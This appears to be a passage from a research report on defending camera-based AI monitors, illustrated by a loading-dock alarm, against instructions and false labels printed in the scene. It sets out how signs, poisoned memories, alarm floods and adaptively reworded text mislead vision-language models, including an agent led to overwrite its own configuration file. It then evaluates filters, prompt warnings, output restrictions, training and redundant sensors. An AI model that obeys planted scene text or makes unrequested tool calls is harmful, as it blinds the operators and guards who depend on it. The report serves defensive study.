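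*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as assistants that read cloud logs and could run commands. When the prompt allowed them to fix problems, the models ran the planted command verbatim in anywhere from 0 percent of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86 percent (Llama 3.3 70B). When the prompt told them to report findings and make no changes, Llama's rate fell to 30 percent and every other model's was below 2 percent.

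This is only limited reassurance for the dock, because Shah counted commands rather than false statements in the reports, and a summarizing model only writes reports. Shah also found that Google's filter caught none of the 32 attacks in log form and Microsoft's caught one, although both detected the same text by itself. Words from a sign could escape detection in a similar way when they appear inside a caption.

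### Stored pictures and agent memory

Some systems also store pictures and give them to a model when someone asks a question. In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026; not the team that tested adversarial patches) altered small details in pictures and added the pictures to collections of up to 30,000 images. A model wrote the captions, and in one of the two designs the software searched by caption but answered from the picture. A general caption could therefore look harmless while the altered detail misled the answering model. For instance, if someone asked how many toes a rooster has, the model would look closely at the feet, which a general caption need not mention.

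In the largest collections, the software retrieved the altered picture and gave the attacker's answer in 40 to 65 percent of cases. These rates exclude pictures that the team failed to alter convincingly. The attacker has to know the question and insert an edited file, so the result applies to someone who can tamper with video or records, but not to someone who can only put a poster in the camera's view.

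Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, made invisible changes to pictures in the long-term memory of AI assistants. Across five memory systems, the changes led to false answers in 61.6 percent of cases when earlier conversation described the real event, and in 58.4 percent when it didn't. Accurate text beside a picture may therefore offer little protection. This attack also requires changing the image file.

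Text attacks on memory need less access. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes an attack that plants malicious records by asking the agent ordinary questions. The attack in *InjecMEM* (2026) needs only one interaction and no permission to read or edit the memory. A sign at the dock would exploit the same weakness, since the system writes the attacker's words into its records.

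### Burying a true alarm

Alarm flooding means causing so many false alarms that people overlook a true one. A sign that makes the VLM answer "yes" could trigger an alert for all 300 clips from a night at the dock. At one minute each, the guard would need five hours to check them. If the guard opened 30 at random, they would have a 10 percent chance of finding an intruder who appears in only one clip. An attacker could also put up the sign several nights in a row and wait for someone to turn the alerts off. Software that merges repeated alerts would reduce the guard's work but might merge the alert for a real intrusion with the false ones.

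The flood of false entries also damages the records. If there are 300 entries for someone coming in, a search can't separate the real visit from the rest, and a summary may attribute them all to a camera fault.

Attackers can use false alarms to direct attention as well as exhaust it. The security company LevelBlue demonstrated an attack that used text in a failed login to try to make an AI summary name the wrong computer, so that analysts would investigate that computer while the attack continued elsewhere. Pasquini and colleagues caused more than 100 errors within a minute to trigger an alert, which made an AI agent read the logs that contained their text. A false alarm at the dock could likewise lead an AI agent to read an attacker's text if the agent investigates alerts by reading recent captions.

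Karanjai and colleagues included false alarms among their four attack goals. None of these experiments used cameras or measured how often a human guard misses the real event.

### Repairing the records

The most effective defense in these text experiments keeps the attacker's words away from the model. Pasquini and colleagues' software replaces each untrusted field with a neutral label, such as "User#12", before the agent reads the log. People can still read the original log. The defense blocked every attack that the team repeated, but an attacker could still get through a field that the operator failed to identify as untrusted.

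Logs have separate fields for user input, but a caption mixes the system's observations with words from the scene. The dock's software would have to separate them when it creates the record, for example like this:

| Field | Content | What the summarizing model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Clip | Dock camera, 2:14–2:16 a.m. | The full field |
| Coverage | The times of the 16 sampled frames | The full field |
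| Answer | A person came in: yes | The full field |
| Description | A man in a gray jacket carries a box through the door | The full field |
| Scene text | The words on the box, escaped and marked untrusted | Only the label "Scene text 12" |
| Source | A link to the original video | A reference to cite |

Marking text as untrusted is not enough on its own. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, text that imitated the log's structure still corrupted most summaries when tags identified the untrusted fields. The VLM may also quote a sign in its description even when told not to. Separate text-reading software could extract the words from the frames and flag descriptions that repeat them, but a paraphrase might get through. This arrangement applies methods from text systems to cameras and has no published test of its own.

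Pasquini and colleagues found that their agents rarely needed user input to diagnose a fault, but withholding scene text could hide details the dock manager needs, such as the name on a jacket. The software can show the manager that name next to the frame without passing it through the summarizing model.

Separation also can't fix a caption that falsely describes the dock as empty because the VLM followed instructions on a sign. That caption contains no scene text to remove. Only the footage can reveal the error, so the operator should keep it at least as long as any caption or summary based on it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends records with identifiers, labels and pointers because storing full content in every record is expensive. The operator can follow this advice by storing each video once and linking records to it, but the links stop working if the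 footage is deleted.

Each statement in a summary should link to the frames that support it. *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes a system that captions a frame every 5 seconds, splits each answer into timestamped claims, and verifies them. A claim based on a false caption will agree with that caption, so the check has to return to the picture to catch the error. The result also depends on whether the software gives priority to the caption or the picture when they conflict. *CapMem* (2026), a test of question answering from video captions, keeps the caption-based answer unless the frames provide strong evidence against it. That rule helps an attacker if the caption is false and the picture is dark, so a monitoring system should send such conflicts to a person.

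The claim "Nobody came in" is harder to support because no single frame proves it. The summary should link to every clip from the period and state how much of the video the model received. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) similarly recommends labeling system data with its origin, coverage and uncertainty before a model uses it.

The software should keep all 5,040 captions after it writes the weekly report, and an investigator should start from the captions and video rather than the report. A report that covers only suspicious events should also include the number of events it left out and a link to them. The manager could then open a few of the "normal" events and might recognize that the courier in one doesn't work for any firm that delivers to the dock.

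## Can the model be made to ignore instructions in the scene?

The model can only partly be made to ignore instructions in the scene. The loading dock's operator can hide text from the VLM, warn or train the model to disregard it, and limit what the rest of the system accepts as an answer. Each measure has reduced attack success in experiments, sometimes to zero, but most of those experiments used attacks that weren't designed to get around the defense.

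### Hiding text before it reaches the model

Li and colleagues, who tested signs through smart glasses, also built a filter called TaCo-Guard. It works in four steps:

1. Text-recognition software finds and reads each piece of writing in the picture.
2. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scores each piece from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to act as a malicious instruction.
3. The software blurs every piece that scores above 0.7.
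4. The VLM receives the altered picture along with the user's question.

At the dock, an "Exit" sign should score low and stay legible, while a poster with an instruction to answer "no" should score high. The table shows attack success rates on real photographs before and after filtering.

| Model | Declines to analyze | Wrong exit direction | Denies the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% → 15% | 100% → 12% | 100% → 15% |
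| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% → 4% | 23% → 0% | 88% → 8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% → 8% | 31% → 4% | 69% → 12% |
| GPT-4o | 35% → 4% | 0% | 62% → 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% → 12% | 0% | 62% → 23% |

Li and colleagues say the filter has little effect on normal use, but they give no accuracy figure for clean pictures and call the filter a prototype. They also tried a version inside the model, which compares the original picture with the filtered one and corrects the image tokens that differ most. This version depends on the filter to find the text, and on the two models tested it reached the same success rates as the filter alone.

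An attacker who knows about TaCo-Guard can avoid text that reads like an instruction. A false label, such as a courier firm's name on a jacket, should score low and is often as effective as an order. Faint lettering might escape the text-recognition software, but Nagaraja and colleagues note that it also works less reliably on the model.

The blur has to make the words illegible. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) altered misleading words in 600 pictures and measured how often two VLMs answered correctly. Average accuracy was 57 percent with the words intact. Changing the words' appearance, for example with partial blur, lower contrast or a different font, raised it to only 65 percent. Removing the words or changing their meaning raised it to 87 percent, close to the 89 percent for pictures that never had the words.

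A simpler filter covers all the writing it finds. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) compared this filter with two other defenses. They photographed a table from above, with fruit, three colored baskets and a printed note on it, and asked models which basket a robot should put a piece of fruit in. They tested twenty notes written to change the answer.

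| Defense | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning in the prompt | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second call to check the answer | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| All text masked | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the text masked, no attack succeeded in 5,400 trials, and when the note was harmless, the models did the task as well as they had without masking. But the note was always in the same place under an overhead camera, which made it easier to find than a poster at an angle in poor light would be. Masking could also help an intruder who carries a large sign in front of the body, because the software would paint over the sign and much of the evidence that a person is there.

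### Comparing answers with and without the text

The monitor can also run the same question on the original frame and an edited copy. If the VLM's output is "no" with a poster in view and "yes" once software has covered it, the poster probably changed the output.

Lu and colleagues' system, QuISE, applies this idea without access to the model's internals. The VLM picks out text that could affect the answer to the current question. Software then makes two copies of the picture, replacing that text with different unrelated words in each. If the VLM gives the same valid answer for both copies, the system uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the answer for the original picture, so it can still answer questions that require reading. For example, if the dock's manager asks which firm's name is on a jacket, the two copies show different words, so the answers should differ and the system should keep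 the original answer.

On 8,558 pictures with misleading text, QuISE corrected 68 to 75 percent of the errors the text had caused, depending on the model, and made about 1 percent of the right answers wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 47 to 78 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 73 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Accuracy did not fall on clean pictures of aircraft, food and everyday objects. On clean pictures with questions about their text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 80 percent of its original score with two edited copies, but only 40 percent with one. The method also needs several extra model calls per picture, which would add up quickly at 720 clips a day.

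QuISE's fallback is risky for an alarm because the system keeps an answer that the sign may have caused when the edited copies disagree. The dock could use a more cautious rule and alert the guard if the VLM answers "yes" for either the original clip or a copy with all text masked. A sign that causes a "no" on the original would not affect the copy, provided the software finds the text. If the original and the masked copy have the same false alarm rate, the rule would at most double the three to six false alarms a night estimated earlier, to no more than 12. The rule would not prevent false alarms caused by a sign with an instruction to answer "yes". Nobody appears to have tested it on a monitor.

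Samarakoon and colleagues call the same model a second time to check whether the proposed answer follows the operator's command. This is a weaker kind of comparison because the model receives the picture again, including the note. The remaining failures came mainly from notes written to look like safety notices or official orders.

### What a certified defense can promise

A certified patch defense comes with a mathematical proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the model's answer for a particular picture. Burbano and colleagues suggest that such proofs could extend to signs, which also occupy a limited part of the picture, but leave this to future work.

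One design cuts the picture into overlapping vertical bands, has a model judge each band separately, and takes the majority vote. Suppose each band is *b* pixels wide, a new band starts at every pixel column, and bands wrap around at the edge. A sign *m* pixels wide can then touch at most *m* + *b* − 1 bands. Changing a vote from "yes" to "no" narrows the lead by two, so the sign cannot overturn a "yes" result that leads by more than 2(*m* + *b* − 1) votes.

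This works poorly for a small figure in a wide view. In a picture 336 pixels wide, with 20-pixel bands and a 30-pixel sign, the sign can touch 49 bands, so "yes" needs a lead of more than 98 votes out of 336. But a distant person might be 10 pixels wide and appear in only 29 bands. The other 307 would correctly vote "no", and the system would miss the person even without a sign. Wider bands would show more of the scene, but the sign would also touch more of them.

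The dock could instead raise an alert if any band votes "yes". A sign on the far wall could then not change the votes of bands that show the person but not the sign. However, 336 judgments per picture create many chances for a false alarm. And no voting rule helps if the intruder hides behind a large sign, since the picture then contains no evidence of a person. The proof also covers only the size and number of signs that the operator assumed in advance.

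### Warnings in the operator's prompt

The easiest defense is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the VLM to ignore instructions in the picture. In a test by Samarakoon and colleagues, such a warning stopped nearly all attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash but only three quarters of those on GPT-4o. When the command spelled out the full sorting rule, GPT-4o still followed two of the notes in every trial.

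The models' written explanations may show why. In 99.9 percent of successful attacks, the explanation mentioned the note. The success rate is therefore roughly the share of trials in which the model mentions the note, multiplied by the share of those in which it obeys:

| Model | Mentions the note | Obeys, if it mentions it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29% |
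| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5% |

Gemini often discussed a note and rejected it, and a warning supports that reasoning. When GPT-4o resisted a note, it usually did not mention it, and it usually obeyed the notes it mentioned. Samarakoon and colleagues think this difference is why the warning helped GPT-4o less. *Reading Between the Pixels* also concludes that models differ too much for one defense to suit them all, so an operator should test a warning on the exact model in use.

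Prompts are less effective against false labels, such as "Maintenance" on a jacket, because telling a model to be suspicious doesn't give it a way to check whether the label is true. Lu and colleagues tested a prompt that told the model to inspect suspicious text before answering. It corrected only 19 to 29 percent of the errors the text had caused, and it turned 2 to 13 percent of the right answers wrong.

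An attacker can also keep rewording a sign until it gets past the defense. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Repeat-After-Me* with text added to pictures of documents. The attacker's software revised the text over as many as 50 rounds, using the target model's responses. It tried to make the model call a software tool that the user had not asked for, although the prompt allowed a call only when the user's request required it. Against each of the two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the adapted wording succeeded in 47 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for ready-made wording.

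Chen and colleagues also attacked a simulated version of OpenClaw, an AI agent whose built-in prompts forbid it to follow instructions in outside messages. A typed message combined with an adapted picture made the agent overwrite one of its own configuration files in 90 percent of cases with GPT-5.5 and in all cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Typed text alone succeeded in 0 percent of cases with GPT-5.5 and 32 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

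Someone who can only hang a poster at the dock can't type to the monitor or see its answers, but they could still practice on another model. Text that Chen and colleagues had tuned on Claude Opus 4.7 triggered the unwanted tool call in 20 percent of cases with GPT-5.5 and 39 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A warning is worth including because it takes almost no effort to add, but a low success rate for attacks with fixed wording is weak evidence that the warning will stop an attacker who can practice.

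### Training the model on false text

Training can make a VLM rely more on the scene than on the writing in it, but it may also make the model ignore writing it needs, as happened with the LLaVA models that Waseda and colleagues trained. Qi and colleagues, who created VisualTextTrap, tried to avoid this by processing text and scene separately.

Their design passes the same frames through two encoders, one specialized in text and one in the scene. For each selected part of the picture, the language model receives both vectors and the difference between them. Halfway through the language model, the system measures how well the two agree. Their similarity, *c*, ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, and the system computes a weight from it:

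*w* = (1 − *c*)/2

The weight *w* controls how strongly a conflict classifier influences the choice among four small networks, which specialize in time, actions, objects and positions. It is close to zero when text and scene agree and rises when they conflict, so that the classifier helps send the material to the network trained for that kind of conflict.

The table shows accuracy on videos with text that contradicts the scene. All three versions are based on Qwen3-VL-8B.

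| Version | LLaVA-Video | VideoMME | TemporalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.8% | 28.4% | 12.1% |
| Ordinary extra training | 31.0% | 29.7% | 16.2% |
| Two encoders | 77.1% | 42.6% | 52.7% |

Ordinary training barely helped by itself. Combined with step-by-step reasoning, it reached 55.9 percent on LLaVA-Video but only 23.7 percent on TemporalBench. The two-encoder design did much better but still gave wrong answers for nearly half the TemporalBench videos and more than half the VideoMME ones. Its largest gain was on LLaVA-Video, which also supplied its training videos, so some of that gain may not carry over to other footage.

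Qi and colleagues report, from tests on a subset of the benchmark, that the design keeps its accuracy on videos without added text, but their main results give no separate score for these videos. Running two encoders also takes more computing power. Because the design checks for conflict between the text and the picture, an attacker could try to get around it with words that fit the scene. For example, a man at the door could wear a jacket with a courier's name on it, which wouldn't conflict with the picture the way "The dock is empty" would.

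### Training against faint pixel changes

Text filters offer no protection against faint pixel changes. Adversarial training prepares a model for such changes by including them in its training. If *V* is a video, *d* a change to its pixels and *e* the largest change allowed per pixel, the training looks for model settings *s* that achieve

min over *s* of [ max over *d* of loss(*s*, *V* + *d*) ], with every pixel of *d* between −*e* and *e*.

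The inner step finds the change that does the most damage, and the outer step adjusts the model so that it does less.

In FrameShield, Nafez and colleagues applied this to the kind of surveillance system they had attacked. Training videos usually have only one label each, which makes the practice attacks too weak, so the team had a model label each 16-frame chunk of the abnormal videos. Many of these labels were wrong, so they also distorted a moving region in normal videos to add artificial anomalies whose timing they knew exactly.

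The table compares FrameShield with VAD-CLIP. The scores are AUROC, for which guessing gives 50 percent.

| Footage | VAD-CLIP, clean | VAD-CLIP, attacked | FrameShield, clean | FrameShield, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-Crime | 88.0% | 8.2% | 80.2% | 78.7% |
| ShanghaiTech | 97.5% | 3.6% | 89.5% | 87.1% |
| TAD | 92.7% | 5.1% | 85.1% | 77.2% |
| UCSD Ped2 | 98.4% | 6.3% | 97.1% | 81.3% |

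The protection lowers scores on clean footage by about 8 points in three of the four collections. Two stronger attacks lowered FrameShield's score on UCF-Crime further, to about 72 percent. FrameShield is also much worse at finding the abnormal moments within an abnormal video, scoring 60 percent on clean UCF-Crime footage and 53 percent under attack.

FrameShield's main limitation is that it trains only against changes of up to half a brightness step, which are mostly too small to survive in an ordinary video file. Training it against changes of one or two full steps reduced its performance on clean footage almost to chance.

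*AVERT* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) repairs the model's processing only when an answer looks suspicious. It compares activity inside the model with typical activity on clean pictures and finds the most unusual components. It then checks whether the answer becomes much less likely without those components, and whether the answer stays likely when it replaces the question with an unrelated one, such as a sum. If either is true, the model answers again with those components removed.

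On four open models, the defense reduced the average attack success rate from 86–90 percent to at most 0.6 percent, and the models kept at least 96 percent of their normal performance. Nguyen and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the defense. Pictures designed to survive the repair succeeded in 25.8 percent of trials when one picture had to work for many questions, and in 22.9 percent when the attacker knew the question. When the pictures were also designed to pass the two tests, these rates fell to 0 and 14.6 percent, because avoiding detection weakened the attack.

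AVERT therefore still helps against an informed attacker, but the 0.6 percent figure is far too optimistic for that case. The adaptive test covered only one model, Qwen2-VL, and a small number of pictures. The defense also needs access to the model's internals. Its checks compare several words of an answer, so they may work less well when the dock's VLM returns a single digit.

### What a one-digit answer can and cannot stop

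The operator decides what the rest of the system accepts from the VLM, whatever happens inside the model. Suppose the dock's software always asks whether a person came in through the door, and accepts only 1 for yes or 0 for no. Ordinary code then checks the time and applies the alert rule. The VLM has no access to other tools and can't change the rule.

When the model can only answer 0 or 1, an attacker can no longer make it return a forged caption, but can still make it return a false 0.

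| What the sign tries to cause | Result if the code accepts only 0 or 1 |
|---|---|
| A false caption in the database | Fails, because no caption gets through |
| Stored text that steers a later model | Fails, because none of the sign's words get through |
| An unwanted action, such as deleting a recording | Fails, because the code performs no action the VLM requests |
| A refusal to analyze the clip | The code receives an invalid answer and can alert the guard |
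| A false alarm | Succeeds if the VLM returns 1 |
| Silence about an intruder | Succeeds if the VLM returns 0 |

A digit contains none of the sign's wording, so it can't pass an instruction to the model that writes the weekly report. But a format check can't distinguish a false 0 from a correct one. In Samarakoon and colleagues' test, the models had to answer in a fixed format and name one of three baskets. The notes still misled them, because the wrong basket was also a valid answer.

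The code has to alert the guard when the model gives an invalid answer. If a system ignores unclear replies, as VESSI does, a sign could prevent an alert by making the model refuse to answer. Forcing the model to choose between the two digits has a similar drawback, since it could turn a refusal into an ordinary-looking 0.

A fixed question also needs testing, because adding detail does not always make it safer. In tests by Samarakoon and colleagues, attacks succeeded 32 percent of the time against GPT-4o and 41 percent against Gemini when the command included the full sorting rule, compared with 19 and 21 percent when a short command named only the basket. Some notes worked by changing the rule, which was possible only when the command stated one.

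Because a bare digit gives no reason, the operator could also ask the model for a short reason in a separate field that only the guard and ordinary code can read. Successful notes nearly always appeared in the models' explanations, so the code could send the guard any clip whose reason mentions writing. A reason that doesn't mention writing would be weak evidence that the clip contains none, because an attacker might use a sign that tells the model not to mention it.

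The alert rule can limit the damage from a false 0. If the detector finds a person and the VLM answers 0, the code can lower the alert's priority instead of canceling it. The guard gets more false alarms, but a sign that fools only the VLM can't hide the intruder completely. The code could also use an independent sensor on the door to overrule the VLM.

### Does filtering fail in open places?

Burbano and colleagues call it naive to rely on filtering text or authenticating instructions, which they argue are "only effective in highly constrained deployment settings". Authentication requires a known group of people whose instructions count, such as the members of a household with a smart speaker. On a public street or in a disaster zone, a robot may have to follow instructions from a stranger. Filtering out text would remove the abilities that make a VLM useful there. They point to videos of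 self-driving cars struggling with road workers who direct traffic with signs. In their view, the robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate, given its surroundings and task.

This argument is strong for robots and cars but much weaker for the dock's alarm. The camera doesn't move, and nobody in front of it has a legitimate reason to give it instructions, so the system doesn't have to work out whose instructions to trust. The alarm also only has to detect whether a person came in, which doesn't require reading text. Masking all text should therefore have little effect on accuracy, except where the masks hide part of the picture. The dock is one of the constrained settings that Burbano and colleagues exempt from their criticism, so the two positions are compatible.

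The manager may need the dock's records to include the name on a jacket or the number on a truck, so the operator can process each clip twice. In one pass, the VLM receives masked frames and returns a digit for the alarm. In the other, it receives the original frames and writes a caption for the records, which the software stores with any scene text marked as untrusted. A sign can still corrupt the caption, but the caption doesn't affect whether the guard gets an alert. The drawback is a second model call for every clip.

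Even for the alarm, masking works only on text the software finds, and it doesn't help against a pattern that hides a person or against a visit that falls between frames. Some fixed tasks also depend on writing. Cleveland and Dallas use city cameras to detect graffiti, among other things, and a filter that covers all lettering would hide much of the graffiti.

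## Which extra sensors would catch what the camera model misses?

Masking text can't prevent every missed entry, so the loading dock needs another channel, meaning a sensor and the software that interprets its signal. The extra channel is worth its cost only if it keeps working when the camera model fails.

### Independent failures and common causes

Suppose a sign makes the camera model miss 80 percent of entries, and a magnetic contact on the dock door misses 5 percent. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, 4 percent of entries (0.8 × 0.05) get past both.

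Some events defeat both at once. A power cut or a broken network switch could silence the camera and the contact together, and so could an employee who turns off the alarm. This is a common-cause failure. If *c* is the chance that such a cause is present during an entry, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the miss rates when it is absent, the combined miss rate is

*m* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*m*₁*m*₂

With *c* at 10 percent, the dock's two sensors both miss 13.6 percent of entries instead of 4 percent. Adding a third sensor that misses 10 percent of entries would lower the combined miss rate only to 10.4 percent if the shared cause also defeats that sensor. Keeping two sensors and halving *c* would lower the rate to 8.8 percent. An operator should therefore look for shared power supplies, cables and switches before buying more sensors.

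*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) describes a design for driverless freight trains that uses this separation extensively. Its two channels have different cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring, and no link to each other. The remaining common cause of failure is weather, such as fog or snow, which spoils both pictures.

Separate hardware doesn't help if the channels share their evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) measured this for AI reviewers that decide by a two-out-of-three vote, in random simulations with 450 unsafe tasks for each kind of fault. The vote failed in 0.4 percent of cases normally and in 99.6 percent when the reviewers shared a faulty observation. The bad observation alone made each reviewer wrong more than nine times out of ten, so the vote could fail without the reviewers influencing one another. Three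 VLMs that receive the same frames of a sign would have a similar weakness.

### What each channel senses

The last column of the table is partly inference, since few researchers have tested signs on anything except VLMs.

| Channel | What it senses | What defeats it | Could a printed sign affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second VLM, same frames | The same picture | Darkness, gaps between frames | Yes, possibly the same sign |
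| Object detector | Shapes it has learned | Adversarial patches, darkness | Words rarely, patterns yes |
| Video motion detector | Changes in brightness | Low contrast, a replayed video | Hardly, unless the sign moves |
| Camera at another angle | Visible light from another side | Darkness, shared cables | Only if legible from there |
| Thermal camera | Heat radiation | Materials that disguise heat | Ordinary ink, probably not |
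| Radar | Reflected radio waves | Obstacles, stray reflections | No |
| Event camera | Brightness changes at each pixel | Stillness, a covered lens | Hardly, unless the sign moves |
| Microphone | Sound | Noise, a quiet intruder | No, but speech might |
| Door contact | The door opening | Entry by another route | No |
| Human review | Video and context | Fatigue, too many alerts | As a false label, yes |

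A second VLM is the easiest channel to add but the least independent of the first. It can help because a sign that fools one model may not fool another. However, some signs have fooled models from several companies, and no VLM can detect a visit that happens between the frames it receives.

An object detector doesn't follow written orders, though a printed pattern may hide a person from it. Liang and colleagues computed a separate patch for each model, so their results don't show how often one shirt would defeat both a detector and a VLM. A motion detector is cruder and harder to fool with print, since it only compares the brightness of successive frames. According to *Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems* (Bowen, Sohinki and Potter, 2017), a guide written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a motion detector responds best to movement across the view and may miss a person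 in gray against a gray background. Both detectors depend on the dock's camera, so replayed footage defeats them along with the VLM.

A sign that fools one camera would probably fail against a second camera placed far to one side, because signs that usually worked head-on in tests by Ling and colleagues mostly failed at 60 degrees. The models behind the two cameras may still make the same mistakes, however. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) tested neural networks that viewed three-dimensional digits from different directions, and concluded that errors should not be assumed to be independent even when the data differ, though this was a preliminary result on a toy task.

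Thermal cameras and radar don't rely on visible light. A thermal camera records the long-wave infrared radiation that objects give off, so it works in the dark. Ink and paper at the same temperature should look much alike in a thermal image, while a warm person stands out. Radar measures the distance and speed of whatever reflects its radio waves. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) note in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* that radar is largely unaffected by poor light and works well in bad weather, but that reflections off other surfaces can create ghost targets. A metal-walled dock could produce many of these.

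An event camera reports a pixel only when its brightness changes, with microsecond precision. A sign on a wall would produce almost no signal in steady light, but the same is true of a person standing still. For *Event Stream based Multi-Modal Video Anomaly Detection* (2026), Zhu, Niu and colleagues recorded people breaking safety rules in pharmaceutical laboratories and production areas, for instance by running or throwing things. Anomaly detection reached an AUROC of 75.3 percent with video alone, 78.2 with events alone and 80.9 with both, or 82.3 with extra training to align the two.

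The gain is modest, and a single hybrid camera supplied both signals, so tape over its lens would block both. The second signal also has to come from the scene itself. For another collection, earlier researchers had made event data by filming the old surveillance videos on a monitor. Adding this data slightly lowered the scores of two existing systems and raised a third system's score by about one point.

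A door contact is probably the best first purchase for the dock. A simple magnetic switch costs about $10, but Bowen and colleagues warn that someone with little knowledge can defeat it. A balanced switch, which also raises an alarm if someone brings another magnet near it, is much harder to defeat. The balanced switch should trigger once the door moves 2.5 centimeters, regardless of what the intruder wears or how briefly the door stays open. It can't detect someone who cuts through the wall, hides inside before closing time or walks in while the door is already open. Large roll-up doors, common at docks, also tend to slip out of alignment and cause false alarms.

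A guard who checks only the clips the VLM has flagged can remove false alarms but can't recover an entry the VLM missed. With the sign that hides 80 percent of entries from the VLM, a guard who wrongly dismisses one real alert in ten raises the share missed to 82 percent. A guard can't watch every camera either. Bowen and colleagues say that even eight would be very difficult for one operator to monitor. The guard's time is better used reviewing clips that another sensor has picked out. A person is unlikely to obey a poster addressed to an AI, though a courier's jacket may fool both a guard and a model.

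### Choosing an alert rule

Suppose three independent channels each miss 10 percent of entries, and each raises a false alarm on 1 percent of clips, or three times in a night of 300 clips. The operator has to decide how many channels must report a person before the guard gets an alert. An attacker might stop one channel from reporting anyone, or make it report a person in every clip.

| Alert if | Entries missed | Missed, one channel silenced | False alarms a night | False alarms, one channel forced to "yes" |
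|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any channel reports | 0.1% | 1% | 8.9 | 300 |
| Two of three report | 2.8% | 19% | 0.09 | 6 |
| All three report | 27.1% | 100% | 0.0003 | 0.03 |

If three channels each independently miss 10 percent of entries, a system that requires two of them to agree misses 2.8 percent. Exactly two channels miss 2.7 percent of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9), and all three miss 0.1 percent of the time. Once an attacker silences one channel, the other two must both detect the entry, which happens 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Alerting when any one channel reports an entry makes the system much harder to silence but much easier to flood with false alarms.

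Nearly nine false alarms a night would exceed the design goal in NRC guidance for nuclear plant perimeters. That goal is at most one false alarm and one nuisance alarm per zone per day, according to *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm* (Russell, 2025). A nuisance alarm has a real but harmless cause, such as an animal. Two-of-three voting would meet the false-alarm goal, with about one false alarm every 11 nights.

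Many products combine two sensors in one unit and cut false alarms by sounding only when both detect an intruder. Bowen and colleagues calculate that if each sensor detects 95 percent of intruders, the pair detects only about 90 percent, and an intruder who defeats either sensor defeats the unit. They advise against replacing two separate sensors with such a unit at high-security sites. NVIDIA's alert-verification design can have the same weakness, because its VLM can overrule the detector. With the sign in place, an alarm that required reports from both the dock's camera model and its door contact would miss 81 percent of entries, while one that accepted a report from either would miss 4 percent.

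Alerts at the dock don't all need the same response. The guard could check the footage after one report, and someone could go to the door after two. This keeps the low miss rate of the "any channel" rule and reserves in-person checks for stronger evidence.

### When the door opens and the caption reports nothing

A fixed rule that only counts votes discards useful information about which channels disagree. Suppose the camera model misses 10 percent of entries on an ordinary night and 80 percent with the sign in view, while the contact sensor misses 5 percent in both cases. If the misses are independent, real entries divide as follows:

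| Channels that report the entry | No sign | Sign in view |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 85.5% | 19% |
| Door contact only | 9.5% | 76% |
| Camera model only | 4.5% | 1% |
| Neither | 0.5% | 4% |

With the sign present, the door contact and the VLM usually disagree, rather than only occasionally. If the door opens at 2:14 a.m. while the caption reads "no activity", the software should alert the guard and attach the video from just before and after. It should compare the contact's signal with the VLM's yes-or-no answer rather than with the wording of the caption.

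It is also worth investigating when the camera shows a person inside but the door sensor has recorded no opening. The person may have come in another way, or someone may have disabled the sensor.

The door contact and the VLM will also disagree when there is no attack. For example, an employee who opens the door for 4 seconds has an even chance of not appearing in any of the dock's frames. The software can reduce these cases by using the contact's signal to select extra frames and query the VLM again. The new answer can add detail for the guard, but it shouldn't cancel the alert, because the sign would then control the outcome again.

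A guard who receives many such alerts in one week should have someone inspect the camera's view. The cause may be a dirty lens, a failing contact or a new poster on the wall.

### Clocks and silent sensors

Channels can be compared reliably only if their clocks agree. If the door contact's clock runs three minutes fast, it records a 2:14 entry as 2:17, and the software compares the entry with a later clip that shows an empty dock. An entry near a clip boundary can also be matched to the wrong clip, so the software should check every clip that overlaps a short window around the door opening.

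The length of that window matters most for rules that require sensors to agree. Bowen and colleagues say that sensors combined in one unit usually have to respond within a few seconds of each other. If two sensors produce *r*₁ and *r*₂ unrelated false signals an hour, the expected number of accidental matches an hour is about 2*r*₁*r*₂*w*, where *w* is the longest allowed gap in hours. If each sensor produces six false signals an hour, a 10-second gap gives an average of one accidental match every five hours, while a 2-minute gap gives more than two an hour. But if the allowed gap is too short, the rule rejects a real intruder who reaches one sensor well before the other.

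Each channel also needs to report its own condition, because a missing signal can mean that nobody is there, the cable is broken or someone has cut it. Bowen and colleagues recommend tamper switches on sensor housings and line supervision, which monitors the link between sensor and alarm center. Camera software can check that new frames keep arriving, differ from earlier ones and still show fixed landmarks. Possenti and colleagues point out that software that combines sensors can hide a deteriorating one without identifying it, so the system should record each channel's output separately.

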